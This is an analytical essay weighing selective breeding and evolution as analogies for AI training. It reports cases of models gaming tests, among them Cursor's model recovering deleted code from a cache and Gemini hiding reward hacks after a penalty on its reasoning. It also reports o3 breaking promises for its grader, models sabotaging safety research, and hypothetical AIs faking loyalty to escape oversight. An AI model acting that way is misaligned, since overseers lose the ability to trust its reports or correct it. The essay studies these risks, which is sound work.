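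A few bits can change a model's behavior a great deal. Morris and colleagues froze a language model with about 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 new ones, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a set of mathematical word problems from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 parameters on worked examples raised it to only 83%. The model must have had most of the necessary skill already, and may have met similar problems in pretraining, so a tiny adjustment was enough to bring that skill out.

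A disposition might work the same way. A model trained on web text can imitate very many characters, and picking one out of a thousand takes only 10 bits. If that is roughly what happens when developers turn a predictor into an assistant, then sparse feedback is enough to pick out a good character, though a faulty score could pick out a bad one with just as little feedback.

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models both to write code and to be helpful, honest and harmless. The disposition that worries people therefore comes partly from reinforcement learning, where feedback is sparser than in pretraining. Kaplan expects that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that Anthropic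 has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

### Making sparse feedback denser

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the practical problem with a single score. A model may call other programs hundreds of times during a task. If it tries to call one that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on, the mistake hardly affects the final reward.

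The company's remedy, which has no equivalent in breeding, is to give feedback at the point where the mistake occurred. It inserts a short hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next words. It then trains the model to give the changed probabilities without the hint. The model is also still rewarded for the whole task.

It didn't make the rest of the training safe. In some tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program, and automatic tests determined whether it had succeeded. In one case the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered a deleted piece of the original code. Like the flour beetles that kept their numbers down by eating larvae, the model met the criterion in a way nobody had intended. Cursor found the problem by monitoring what the model did,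 and the reward alone would not have revealed it.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

Simplicia's other answer is that developers often penalise a model for drifting away from its pretrained version. In a simple form, training then maximises

reward − β × divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and the penalty is this divergence multiplied by β. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1 gives a divergence of ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8. Suppose that answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. With β at 0.1, the penalty for certainty would be 1.38, which is more than the reward, and reward minus penalty is highest when the answer has a probability of about 2%. With β at 0.001, the penalty for certainty is only 0.014, so it hardly restrains the model.

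The size of the penalty varies in practice. In their mathematics experiments, Morris and colleagues used a β of 0.001 for one set of training runs and no penalty for another. Training programs also average the penalty over an answer in different ways, so the exact effect of a given β will vary.

Even a strong penalty only protects against behaviour that was already rare. If the pretrained model flatters people in 10% of its answers, making it flatter them every time gives a divergence of only 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, which a reward of 1 easily outweighs. The penalty also applies only to the training prompts, so a model could stay close to its original behaviour on those and still change elsewhere.

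### Breeding is sparse too

The Siberian team supplied at most a few bits of feedback per parent and still got foxes that whimper for human company. Like natural selection, their breeding shaped the brain only indirectly, through the genome. If sparse feedback were enough to explain why humans don't want to spread their genes, breeders should also have trouble instilling dispositions. Their successes therefore count against Simplicia's diagnosis, although she cites loyal dogs in support of her side.

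The breeders' score was close to the trait because they recorded how each fox reacted to a person. In natural selection, the score was the number of descendants, which depends on everything an animal does, so any drive that usually increased that number could spread.

The fox breeders also started with animals that already varied in tameness, so a few bits of feedback per generation were enough to make an existing tendency stronger and more common, much as 13 parameters were enough to bring out a skill in a pretrained model. Building a disposition from nothing with such sparse feedback would take far longer. A concern for gene copies would have had to start from nothing, since no ancestor had the concept. This explains the absence of that concern in humans at least as well as the sparse feedback does. A model trained on text, by contrast, has concepts for most of the things its developers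 want.

Measuring every wag of a fox's tail would have given the breeders thousands of times more feedback, but they still could not have told whether the fox liked company or cared about the person. If they had wanted foxes that cared about people, a single pass or fail per fox on a test that distinguished the two motives would have been more useful than all the extra data on tails.

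## Whether a bred disposition would survive general intelligence

A friendly dog has few ways to act on its friendliness. It can follow a person around, lick a hand or bark at a burglar, and if its motives differ a little from what the breeder had in mind, not much happens. A mind that could plan for decades and rebuild its surroundings would have many more ways to act on the same motives. The general-intelligence objection to the breeding reply starts from this difference:

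1. No animal that people have bred can reason about any subject it likes, make long plans or remake its surroundings.
2. Humans can, and they are the only known case in which selection produced such a mind.
3. Humans used this ability to find new ways of satisfying their drives, and some of the new ways, such as sex with contraception, no longer lead to reproduction.
4. An AI that becomes generally capable will gain new options too.
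5. So the good behaviour of tame animals says little about how a capable AI would behave, and human history says more.

The objection is to the reply's premise that a disposition will last as a system becomes more capable. In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but thinks the differences don't affect the lesson. He thinks things went wrong in humans because they gained more options. Parents in industrial societies can improve a child's life in many ways without affecting gene frequencies, so the link between parental love and fitness has weakened, although the love may be as strong as ever. Doomimir expects this to happen more as minds become more powerful, because a more capable optimizer chooses from a wider range of outcomes, and the one it chooses is unlikely to preserve anything its goals leave out.

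### More options and no rehearsal

The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen defended the evolution argument in a post about the 2025 book, and a commenter there explained why the breeding analogy seemed worse. The commenter argued that human drives went through a particular kind of change, as people moved from a world they could hardly alter to one with far more possible actions, including actions that change the world itself. An AI that goes from answering questions in a chat window to running its own technology would face the same kind of change. The commenter thought it "essentially guaranteed" that some of the new options would satisfy the AI's preferences better without human oversight.

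The commenter argues that developers could try to test this change in two ways, and that both would fail. They could extend the AI's power gradually, which the commenter compares to giving a rebellious general one battalion at a time. Or they could trick the AI into believing that it could take over. But nobody knows how to test what a person would do as emperor of the galaxy, because the person wouldn't believe the scenario.

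A simple calculation shows the problem with the gradual method. Suppose a disloyal general values his present post at 10, ruling the country at 100 and a failed revolt at 0. He gains from revolting only if his chance of success is above 10%.

| Forces under his command | Chance of success | Expected value of revolt |
|---|---|---|
| One battalion | 1% | 1 |
| Half the army | 8% | 8 |
| Whole army | 60% | 60 |

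A loyal general and this disloyal one behave identically until late in the test. The maze with red doors posed the same problem, but here the first situation in which the two behave differently is the revolt itself.

However, the example starts with a general who is already disloyal, plans ahead and hides his intentions. The dispute is about whether training would produce such a general. A less careful one would probably abuse his first battalion, and a breeder could stop there. The commenter also leaves out a third method, looking for disloyalty in what the system is thinking. The "guarantee" fails for an AI that wants people to stay in charge, since no option that removes their oversight could satisfy that preference better.

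### Dogs bred for intelligence

Simplicia answers Doomimir with a thought experiment. If people bred dogs for intelligence while continuing to breed them for loyalty and friendliness, she would expect the dogs to remain approximately loyal and friendly as they overtook us, and to grant humans a share in "their hyperdog star empire". She doesn't recommend the project, and would rather leave the world to another generation of humans. She claims only that the breeders would have meaningful control over the result.

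*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* is on the same side of the debate but describes a worse outcome. Superintelligent dogs might build a paradise for themselves and fill it with ideal owners, who love and play with them more than any human could. They might ignore the original humans, alter them by force, or kill them as a side effect of the building.

The dogs in both stories are friendly, but Simplicia assumes that they care about people and how people fare, while in the other story they want the experience of having a good owner, which humans happen to provide. We cannot tell from ordinary dogs which assumption is right, because no dog can make a better owner. The fox experiments did not test this difference between liking company and caring about someone's welfare, and it matters much more once the animal can redesign its companions.

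A third possibility is that a dog may be attached to particular people, and pine for its own owner even in the house of a kinder stranger. Parents are attached to their children in this way, and few would exchange a child for a more rewarding one. Such an attachment would protect the people the dogs knew, but it would give less protection to later generations, whose characters the dogs could alter to suit their own taste. People love dogs and have still bred them to suit human taste, producing pugs that struggle to breathe.

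Parental love existed long before anyone could plan, and it survived the arrival of intelligence. But intelligence weakened the effect of that love on gene frequencies. The human case therefore supports Simplicia if she means that the dogs would still feel friendly, and Doomimir if the question is whether their friendliness would still produce what the breeder wanted.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* does not treat its bad ending as inevitable, because breeders who raised dogs to superintelligence would have plenty of time along the way to direct that intelligence towards what is good for humans. The AI equivalent is to improve a model's alignment and abilities together, stopping often to check. The post suggests that companies may already alternate between training for ability and training for character, since training for ability can damage character. This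 hope depends on the breeders having enough time and being able to tell a dog that cares about people from one that enjoys them.

Dogs also differ from language models in that nothing in a dog's genome represents the idea of what humans would want from a companion, so breeders could not attach a motive to that idea. An intelligent dog might eventually grasp it, but by then its motives would already have formed around something else, much as human motives formed before anyone had the concept of genetic fitness. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that current models learn what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean very early, from human text, and argues that this makes the concepts more likely, though not certain, to shape the models' motives.

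### Five million octopuses

Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI misalignment at Redwood Research, proposed a similar thought experiment about octopuses. A company breeds them, many generations a year, until they match the best research scientists at AI companies, selecting throughout for kindness, loyalty and obedience. Some early generations are dishonest under pressure, or pretend to accept the company's rules so that they can influence what their descendants will be like. Later generations pass every behavioural test. In the end, five million octopuses work together over a computer network and have a language that no human understands.

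Greenblatt first put the chance that these octopuses would be plotting to seize power at about 65%, or 50% if they had no private language. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, put it at about 90%. After more thought, Greenblatt lowered his estimates to about 50% and 20% because he had decided that clean test results from very clever octopuses were stronger evidence than he had first thought. One estimate fell by 30 points after nothing but discussion, which shows that these figures reflect intuitions. Breeding experiments on real animals do little to narrow them.

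One commenter did appeal to those experiments, arguing that because foxes became friendly in a few generations, friendliness must be much simpler to breed than the ability to do AI research. The octopuses would therefore become friendly first, and the commenter saw no reason for them to turn against people later. Another replied that dogs are a special case because they lived with humans for some 10,000 years and had to cooperate with them in hunting and herding, whereas a company might breed its octopuses in isolation. A third warned that the octopuses might gain most of the power without plotting to, because organisations that let them make decisions might outcompete those that didn't.

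### An overseer who is only slightly less capable

In Simplicia's story, the dogs overtake their breeders. Christiano's version of the breeding reply is meant to avoid this. He points out that natural selection involved no attempt at robustness, whereas developers can have a nearly as capable system oversee the one in training. Before developers have an extremely intelligent AI, they will have, or could choose to train, a slightly less intelligent one, and another before that. In 2018, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky and Soares tended to assume, unreasonably, a huge gap between the system in training and its supervisor.

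Christiano applied the same idea to breeding in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. If the smartest of the currently friendly humans ran the breeding programme, carefully and without a break, he thinks it would plausibly fail only at "a level very far beyond current human abilities". Unlike in any breeding that people have done, each generation would supply the breeders of the next, so the breeders would become more intelligent too. He also argues that no foreseeable training method requires AI developers to make the leap described in the general-intelligence objection, where they align a system at a low level of intelligence and then hope that the alignment holds at a high one. They can keep training as intelligence gradually rises.

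How far such a chain could reach depends on what happens to mistakes. Suppose it takes 50 steps to get from today's systems to vastly superhuman ones, and at each step there is a 1% chance that a serious fault slips past the overseer. The chance of getting through all 50 without one is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

With a 0.1% chance of a missed fault per step, it would be 0.95. The calculation treats faults as permanent and independent, and either assumption could be wrong. A cleverer overseer might find and repair a fault that an earlier one missed. But an overseer with a fault might tend to approve of the same fault in its successor.

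Christiano concedes some points to Yudkowsky that make the programme harder. He does not expect much time between weak AI systems and very strong ones. He also agrees that, above some level of ability, AIs with many different motives would all do well in training, because doing well is how an AI keeps its influence. Selecting for good performance would then no longer favour good motives, just as breeders could not select for tameness if every fox had learned to act tame when tested. The overseers would have to get the motives right before AIs reached that level or have some way of examining them directly. Christiano thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, using weaker systems.

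Christiano offered no evidence for his boldest claim, that people could perhaps already breed docile superhumans, and no one will test it. The claim depends on docility being easy to select for, as it seems to be in foxes. Yudkowsky accepts that corrigibility probably has a core much simpler than the whole of human values, but he expects that core to be very hard to find by training on human-labelled examples, because deferring to others is an unnatural way of thinking for a mind that pursues goals. Evidence from foxes can't settle this disagreement, because a fox gives up nothing by being docile. Yudkowsky also doubts that chains of AI systems supervising one another would work in practice, or be fast enough to keep up with developers who didn't use them.

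Davis, writing as Simplicia in the comments on *The Standard Analogy*, concedes that superintelligent agents will in the long run get what they want and destroy everything else as a side effect. But AI may be able to do a great deal of useful thinking before anyone builds a system whose goals must be exactly right, and some of that thinking could go into getting the goals right. A bred disposition would then have to last only until better methods replaced it.

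### MIRI's answer to the breeding objection

In an online discussion of the 2025 book, Davis also asked for MIRI's response to Christiano's remarks on breeding, having found none in the supplement to the fourth chapter. Davis quoted the remarks and said they would be a huge blow to the book's argument if they were right. A MIRI staff member replied, but warned that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen the answer and that both might be lukewarm about it.

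The answer was the objection about the tiger's orange coat: selection leaves untested qualities free to vary, and an AI can vary in far more ways than a dog. Even dog breeders could not produce bulldogs and pugs without breathing problems. The staff member compared training to raising children who learn to look obedient, pass every inspection, and show quite different values once they leave home. Many internal designs would pass the same tests, and most would not be what the programmers intended.

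This objection differs from the one about general intelligence because it would apply to a system of any ability. The two are related, though, because an untested quality that does no harm in a weak system may do a great deal in a strong one. The staff member's worry was partly that nobody knows when such a quality, like the colour of the tiger, will begin to matter.

Davis replied that counting the designs that pass a test doesn't tell us which of them training will find. Networks tend to learn simple functions, so a pessimist has to argue that the simplest function that fits the data is a dangerous one. The underlying disagreement was about how orderly training is. The book suggests that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to come out differently if developers trained it twice. Davis thought the evidence favoured a more regular process, whose result depends on the data and the network's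 design in ways that people can study beforehand. Draxler and colleagues (2018) found that paths of low loss connect networks from separate training runs. Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on different data can learn internal representations so alike that one model can use another's without extra training. Both findings suggest that training depends less on chance, but neither is about goals. Two models could represent the world in the same way and still prefer different things.

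The staff member accepted that the bias towards simplicity was real but considered it too weak to settle the matter, and argued that developers should assume they don't know how to choose the right data until they can show that they do. A second staff member asked why the simplest function should be a safe one. Davis did not claim that it would be, and agreed that nobody could vouch for the data once AIs were training other AIs on machine-written text faster than people could check it. The second staff member pointed out that most companies' plans lead to that situation. The argument had by then moved from tigers and dogs to Christiano's question of whether competent supervision can keep pace.

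### MacAskill's list and Gillen's answer

The philosopher Will MacAskill objected to the book's use of evolution in a review. He considers evolution a fair analogy for explaining that developers don't automatically get what they train for, but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. Like Christiano, he points out that developers, unlike natural selection, will be trying to make good behaviour last in new conditions. They can also

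- observe an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to bring out bad behaviour;
- shape an individual mind in detail during training, where selection could only choose among genomes;
- use interpretability tools, which give a partial view of what happens inside a network;
- train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection rewarded heavily.

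A dog breeder has the first of these advantages and, to some extent, the last. The other two are specific to AI, so MacAskill's case goes beyond the breeding reply.

Gillen answered that MacAskill was attacking an argument the book doesn't make. On Gillen's reading, the human case shows only that training shapes preferences in complicated ways, and the book's conclusion depends on further premises about how hard those complications are to detect and fix. MacAskill's first and third points are ways to detect them, and the second and fourth are ways to fix them. Gillen thinks the odd behaviour of existing models shows that neither detection nor fixing works well yet. The worst complications would also appear late. The book concedes that if every complication were visible early and easy to fix, an AI would kill everyone only if its developers were foolish.

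A critic objected that this reading makes the analogy very narrow, since it would cover only a training run that nobody interrupts. Real developers examine intermediate results and change course, and the critic could not remember the book discussing this carefully. Gillen couldn't either, but thought the omission didn't matter for a general audience. Readers who accept that strange goals are hard to detect, and that repairs often fail to generalise, can work out what repeated inspection would achieve.

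If Gillen is right, the human example can't do much to establish the book's conclusion, because the conclusion depends mostly on further premises. According to Gillen, the chapter gives only brief examples of complications that are hard to spot and no support for the claim that some are hard to repair. A complication did appear late in the human case, but nobody was looking for it or trying to repair it, so we can't learn from it how well such efforts would work.

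In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill later wrote that he considers the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", for example, 1 to 40%. He had earlier estimated it at 1 to 10%. None of the responses had persuaded him that alignment is so hard that only a worldwide halt could make a difference.

Faster AI progress would leave less time to test each generation in any plan that resembles breeding. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at the current rate will happen in one year. A new generation of models that now takes a year would then arrive every ten to seventeen weeks. Developers who needed six months to be sure of a model's disposition would immediately fall behind, unless AI sped up testing as much as research. MacAskill also gives a 10 to 20% probability to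 much faster progress.

### Where the human leap came from

Pope, who compares AI training with a person's lifetime of learning, answers the objection differently, by attributing the leap in human abilities to culture. According to the objection, the leap happened because selection had produced a general intelligence, so a sufficiently general AI might leap ahead in the same way.

In most species, each animal learns throughout its life and then dies, and nearly everything it learned is lost. Only its genes carry over, and selection alters those very slowly. Suppose a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years. Then

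2 × 20 years × 31.6 million seconds per year ≈ 1.26 billion updates

take place in one brain for each generation of selection. Once people could teach their children, some of this learning began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would move about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. Brains had been improving gradually all along, and what changed suddenly was that their learning stopped going to waste.

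AI developers have no such reserve to release, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of training millions, deleting each one and keeping only a slight adjustment to the design. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect Soares's sharp left turn, in which abilities outpace alignment, to happen the way it did for humans. Progress could still be very fast if, for instance, AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data, but those are different mechanisms, and people can experiment with both.

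Pope also disputes that modern humans are an example of a trained mind entering new conditions. The brains of people in cities learned there, not in a hunter-gatherer's environment. In AI terms, ancestral and modern people are two training runs on different data, so it isn't surprising that they want different things. This argument is persuasive for desires that depend on upbringing, such as an ambition to be a software engineer, but less so for sexual desire or a taste for sugar, which owe more to genes. And many of the first women to take the contraceptive pill in the 1960s had grown up without it, so adults with settled desires can also take up a new option that separates a desire from its original result.

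The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Pope's fast mechanisms looked very much like culture. He compared AIs that improve AI research to humans working out how to teach other humans, and AIs that seek out training data to humans writing books for their children. Pope considered the first resemblance weak and the second moderate. He added that the right test is to work out what caused the human outcome and ask whether the same causes would have the same effect in AI development, not to look for similarities.

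Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capability as evidence that alignment can survive growing ability, and expected no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance. If AIs do the same sort of research as humans, only faster, the techniques should continue to work. This extrapolation is reasonable as long as the research stays the same sort. However, the general-intelligence objection concerns models gaining the option of escaping their developers' control, and none of the eleven advances had given a model that option.

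### How much one case can support

Pope and Mowshowitz disagreed about what a single case can prove, and Bayes' rule makes the disagreement precise. Suppose someone starts out undecided, at 50%, on whether there is a general tendency for intelligent minds to break away from whatever process shaped them. If there is such a tendency, the human outcome was certain. The question is how likely it was otherwise. If it had only a 5% chance, then

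probability of a general tendency = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%

But if causes peculiar to evolution would have produced the same outcome anyway, the 0.05 becomes 1, and the probability stays at 50%. Pope believes the first number is close to 1, and that Soares's argument for a sharp left turn works only if it is close to 0.

Mowshowitz asked readers to imagine the opposite history, in which civilisation advanced slowly and steadily and people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argued that this would surely reassure us about AI, so the actual history should worry us at least a little. The logic is sound, but the increase in worry may be tiny. Pope replied that the imagined history was almost impossible, given how evolution works. Suppose its chance was one in a thousand. Even if seeing it would have ruled out a general tendency, not seeing it could raise the probability of that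 tendency only from 50% to 50.05%.

One case is also a poor guide to frequency. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then saw one failure in one trial, should put the chance of failure next time at two in three, but rates from about 16% to 99% would still be plausible. The billions of people alive today don't make the sample larger, because they share one evolutionary history. The calculation also assumes that an AI is another draw from the same pool as humanity, which the critics deny.

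Human evolution shows that a drive can fit a selection criterion closely for a very long time and then stop fitting it when new options appear. We can't tell which feature of human evolution was responsible, because nobody chose the criterion, the feedback was sparse, no one had the concept of fitness, and culture arrived suddenly, all in the same species. Selective breeding differs in one of these features, since people choose what to select for, but bred animals lack the intelligence that makes the human case relevant.

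| | Cannot reason generally | Can reason generally |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody chooses the criterion | Wild animals | Humans |
| People choose the criterion | Dogs, foxes, cattle | A generally capable AI |

The breeding reply assumes that choosing the selection criterion helps as much with a mind that can plan as with one that can't, while the general-intelligence objection assumes that the ability to plan cancels most of that benefit. In one discussion of the human analogy, a commenter remarked that any solution to alignment will have to exploit at least one way in which AI differs from human evolution. Two obvious candidates are the ability to choose the criterion and the chance to inspect a mind while it is still too weak to do much harm.

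## What experiments on trained models show

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues tested whether training for X produces X, using a program that played a simple video game. The program earned its reward by reaching a coin, which during training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, as skilfully as before. It had learned to run right, much as the program in the maze might learn to seek red things.

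*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar medical case, in which a program seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. A developer who discovers a fault like this can usually address it, for instance by moving the coin around during training. The 2022 experiment showed that a network can learn the wrong goal, but a careful choice of training cases could have ruled that goal out.

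Later experiments use language models, and their results are more mixed. Some wanted traits spread well beyond the training tasks, but so do some unwanted ones. Researchers have also found a wrong goal that more varied training may not remove.

### Training for good behaviour

The most encouraging results come from OpenAI. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits they wanted a model to have, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility. They used a language model to write difficult conversations that called for these traits in twelve fields, such as law, health and engineering. In one, a user writing a blog post about turmeric asks whether a study the model cited earlier really exists. Each conversation had its own marking criteria, which in this case required the model to withdraw the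 claim and avoid inventing another source.

The researchers then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. One received only ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. The other received conversations about the traits in place of 5% of those tasks. The second model scored 0.607 on new conversations of the same type, and the first scored 0.406.

That result shows only that the measured trait changed. The more important test used 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, covering deception, cheating on code, health advice and many other subjects. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 and got significantly worse on three.

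Some of the gain could have come from overlap between the training conversations and the tests, so Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two more models. In the first model's training, the traits appeared only in conversations about health, which again made up 5% of the training. It improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code. The second model was trained without health or science conversations and still improved across ten evaluations of physical and mental health.

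Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to repeat the study with open models, because OpenAI had not published its training data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step, or 51,200 attempts in all. The main results held for that model but were much weaker for two newer models, so a developer can't assume the effect will be large for every model. They suspect that their synthetic conversations were not good enough to teach the newer models much, and that those models had less room to improve.

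The breeding reply lacked evidence that a disposition can carry over to tasks unlike the ones used to select for it, and these studies provide it. They show less about motives, because a model would do better on most of these tests whether it cared about people or had learned what graders of such conversations like to see.

The results for individual traits also bear on Christiano's hope that corrigibility is an easy target. When Jagadeesh and colleagues tested models that companies had already released, scores had risen steadily from one OpenAI generation to the next, but recent models were still relatively weak on some traits, including corrigibility. The corrigibility questions may have been harder, but the scores provide no evidence that corrigibility is easier to produce than the other traits.

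Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the good behaviour by training both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model that had practised the beneficial traits lost less of its good behaviour in other areas. It also resisted prompts meant to steer it towards harm, but still responded to prompts meant to steer it towards good. The researchers say further work must establish which part of the training caused these effects.

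### Traits nobody trained for

The effects of harmful training can spread in the same way. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow kind of misbehaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect now called emergent misalignment. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may begin to deceive people or give them harmful advice. Other researchers have seen similar effects after training models to cheat on programming tests, and some of those models sabotaged safety research.

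This looks like a correlated response, with shared parameters in place of shared genes. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for such links in the scores of OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. On average, scores on different alignment tests had a rank correlation of only 0.11, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on every test. But the score for the beneficial traits correlated at 0.84 with one test of deception and at 0.85 with a test of factual accuracy. These figures are less reliable than a breeder's genetic correlations, because successive models differ in many ways at once and a newer model may be better at two things for separate reasons.

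One proposed explanation for emergent misalignment has no counterpart in cattle. A model trained on human text can imitate many characters, and training on bad behaviour may select a character who behaves badly in general. Suppose that 1% of the characters a model can imitate are malicious, and that a malicious one is ten times as likely as a helpful one to slip a security flaw into code when nobody asked for it. After three examples of flawed code, the odds have changed from 1 to 99 to

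(1 ÷ 99) × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 10 to 1

in favour of a malicious character. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it would explain why a few bits about code can affect medical advice.

The explanation also suggests a remedy. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, helpful and malicious characters would both write it, so the flaws would not be evidence of malice. Inoculation prompting applies this idea by adding an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Højmark and colleagues call the method a partial remedy, because it narrows the gap between what the developer appears to want and what the training rewards. It can still lead to unwanted behaviour in other situations.

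The basic pattern resembles correlated response, but the traits are linked for a different reason. Milk yield and fertility are genetically correlated in a dairy herd, and a breeder can only look for bulls that are exceptions. The link in a language model can depend on what the training examples imply about the character who produced them, and adding a sentence to the prompt can weaken it, which helps developers. But this also makes side effects harder to forecast, because two sets of examples that reward the same behaviour may imply different things about the character.

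### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut that doesn't do the job. A developer who finds a model discussing such shortcuts might want to penalise the discussion. In October 2026 Google described a case where this happened by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

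Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that did not contribute to any product. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

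Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and that their number rose by the same 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Hacks the reasoning mentions | 888 | 801 |
| Silent hacks | 112 | 459 |

Silent hacks would have become about four times as common, but a developer who judged progress by the words in the model's reasoning would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This is one small run and one comparison, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

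Google's score, like the one used to select Muir's hens, left out something the developer wanted. Counting each hen's eggs omitted the eggs her neighbours lost, and Google's penalty counted talking about shortcuts as well as taking them. Both are failures of outer alignment. The measured trait did move in the chosen direction for Google, which did not always happen with the birds.

But Google's mistake was worse in one respect, because the penalty on reasoning altered the record that would have revealed the problem. A farmer who breeds from the wrong hens can still count the eggs and the dead birds accurately. Muir solved his problem by scoring the whole cage, whereas the solution here is to leave the reasoning out of the reward so that it remains useful as evidence.

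### Whether a model works for its grader

The penalty experiment shows that the model's behaviour changed, but it doesn't establish the model's goal. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models hide their aims, tried to measure one possible goal directly. A model may learn to do whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. They call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker will behave the same way as a model that wants to help, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

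Their method changes what the model believes about the grader and then checks whether its behaviour changes too. They start with two copies of a model. One copy trains on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which imply that the grader likes double quotation marks in computer code while users like single ones. The other copy trains on documents that imply the reverse. Then both write code, and

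gap = rate of double quotes when the grader likes them − rate when users like them

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The documents always contrast the grader's preferences with someone else's because early trials without this contrast failed. If the documents described only the grader's preferences, a model might infer that users shared them and adopt them for the users' sake.

Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models can tell that they are being tested. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated the choice between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that the user would prefer. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please every time.

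They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader more. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and European law, the model's preference changed little during training, so it wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone it had read about.

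Another experiment in the study concerned honesty rather than something harmless like quotation marks. The model had promised a supervisor something and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other set implied the reverse.

| Rate of broken promises | Earlier version | Later version |
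|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the later version, compared with about 2 in the earlier one. The later version often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning.

The 87% was close to the rate before the model had read any of the documents, so the documents about a grader that valued completion did not make an honest model lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed the later version's behaviour, and it then kept its promises 91% of the time. A developer who saw only the 91% would have had no reason to suspect that the honesty depended on the grader.

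Training a model to hack its rewards had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other people had trained this way. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The o3 result fits neither side's favourite example. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, but a language model's training text covers graders and rewards, and o3's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about its score as training went on. In that narrow sense, the inner gap between its learned goal and the training criterion shrank. This is still bad for the developer, who wanted the promise kept and used the score only to bring that about.

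It also weakens the usual remedy of adding training cases that separate the goals. The grader scores the new cases too, so a reward-seeker loses marks on them only when it misjudges what the grader will reward. When the grader makes a mistake, training favours the reward-seeker over the model that does what the developer intended.

The measure detects whether behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, but it doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular type of situation. A model might think about graders during programming tasks, where it has had the most reinforcement learning, and hardly at all in ordinary conversation.

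### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post that proposes a mathematical model of this process, asks when reinforcement learning should produce reward-seeking at all. A network can learn to act well in every training task without ever representing the idea of reward. In the post's model, each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about the grader or doesn't. In a simplified form, if *p* is the share of attempts that include it, training pushes that share up by

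*p*(1 − *p*) × (success rate with it − success rate without it)

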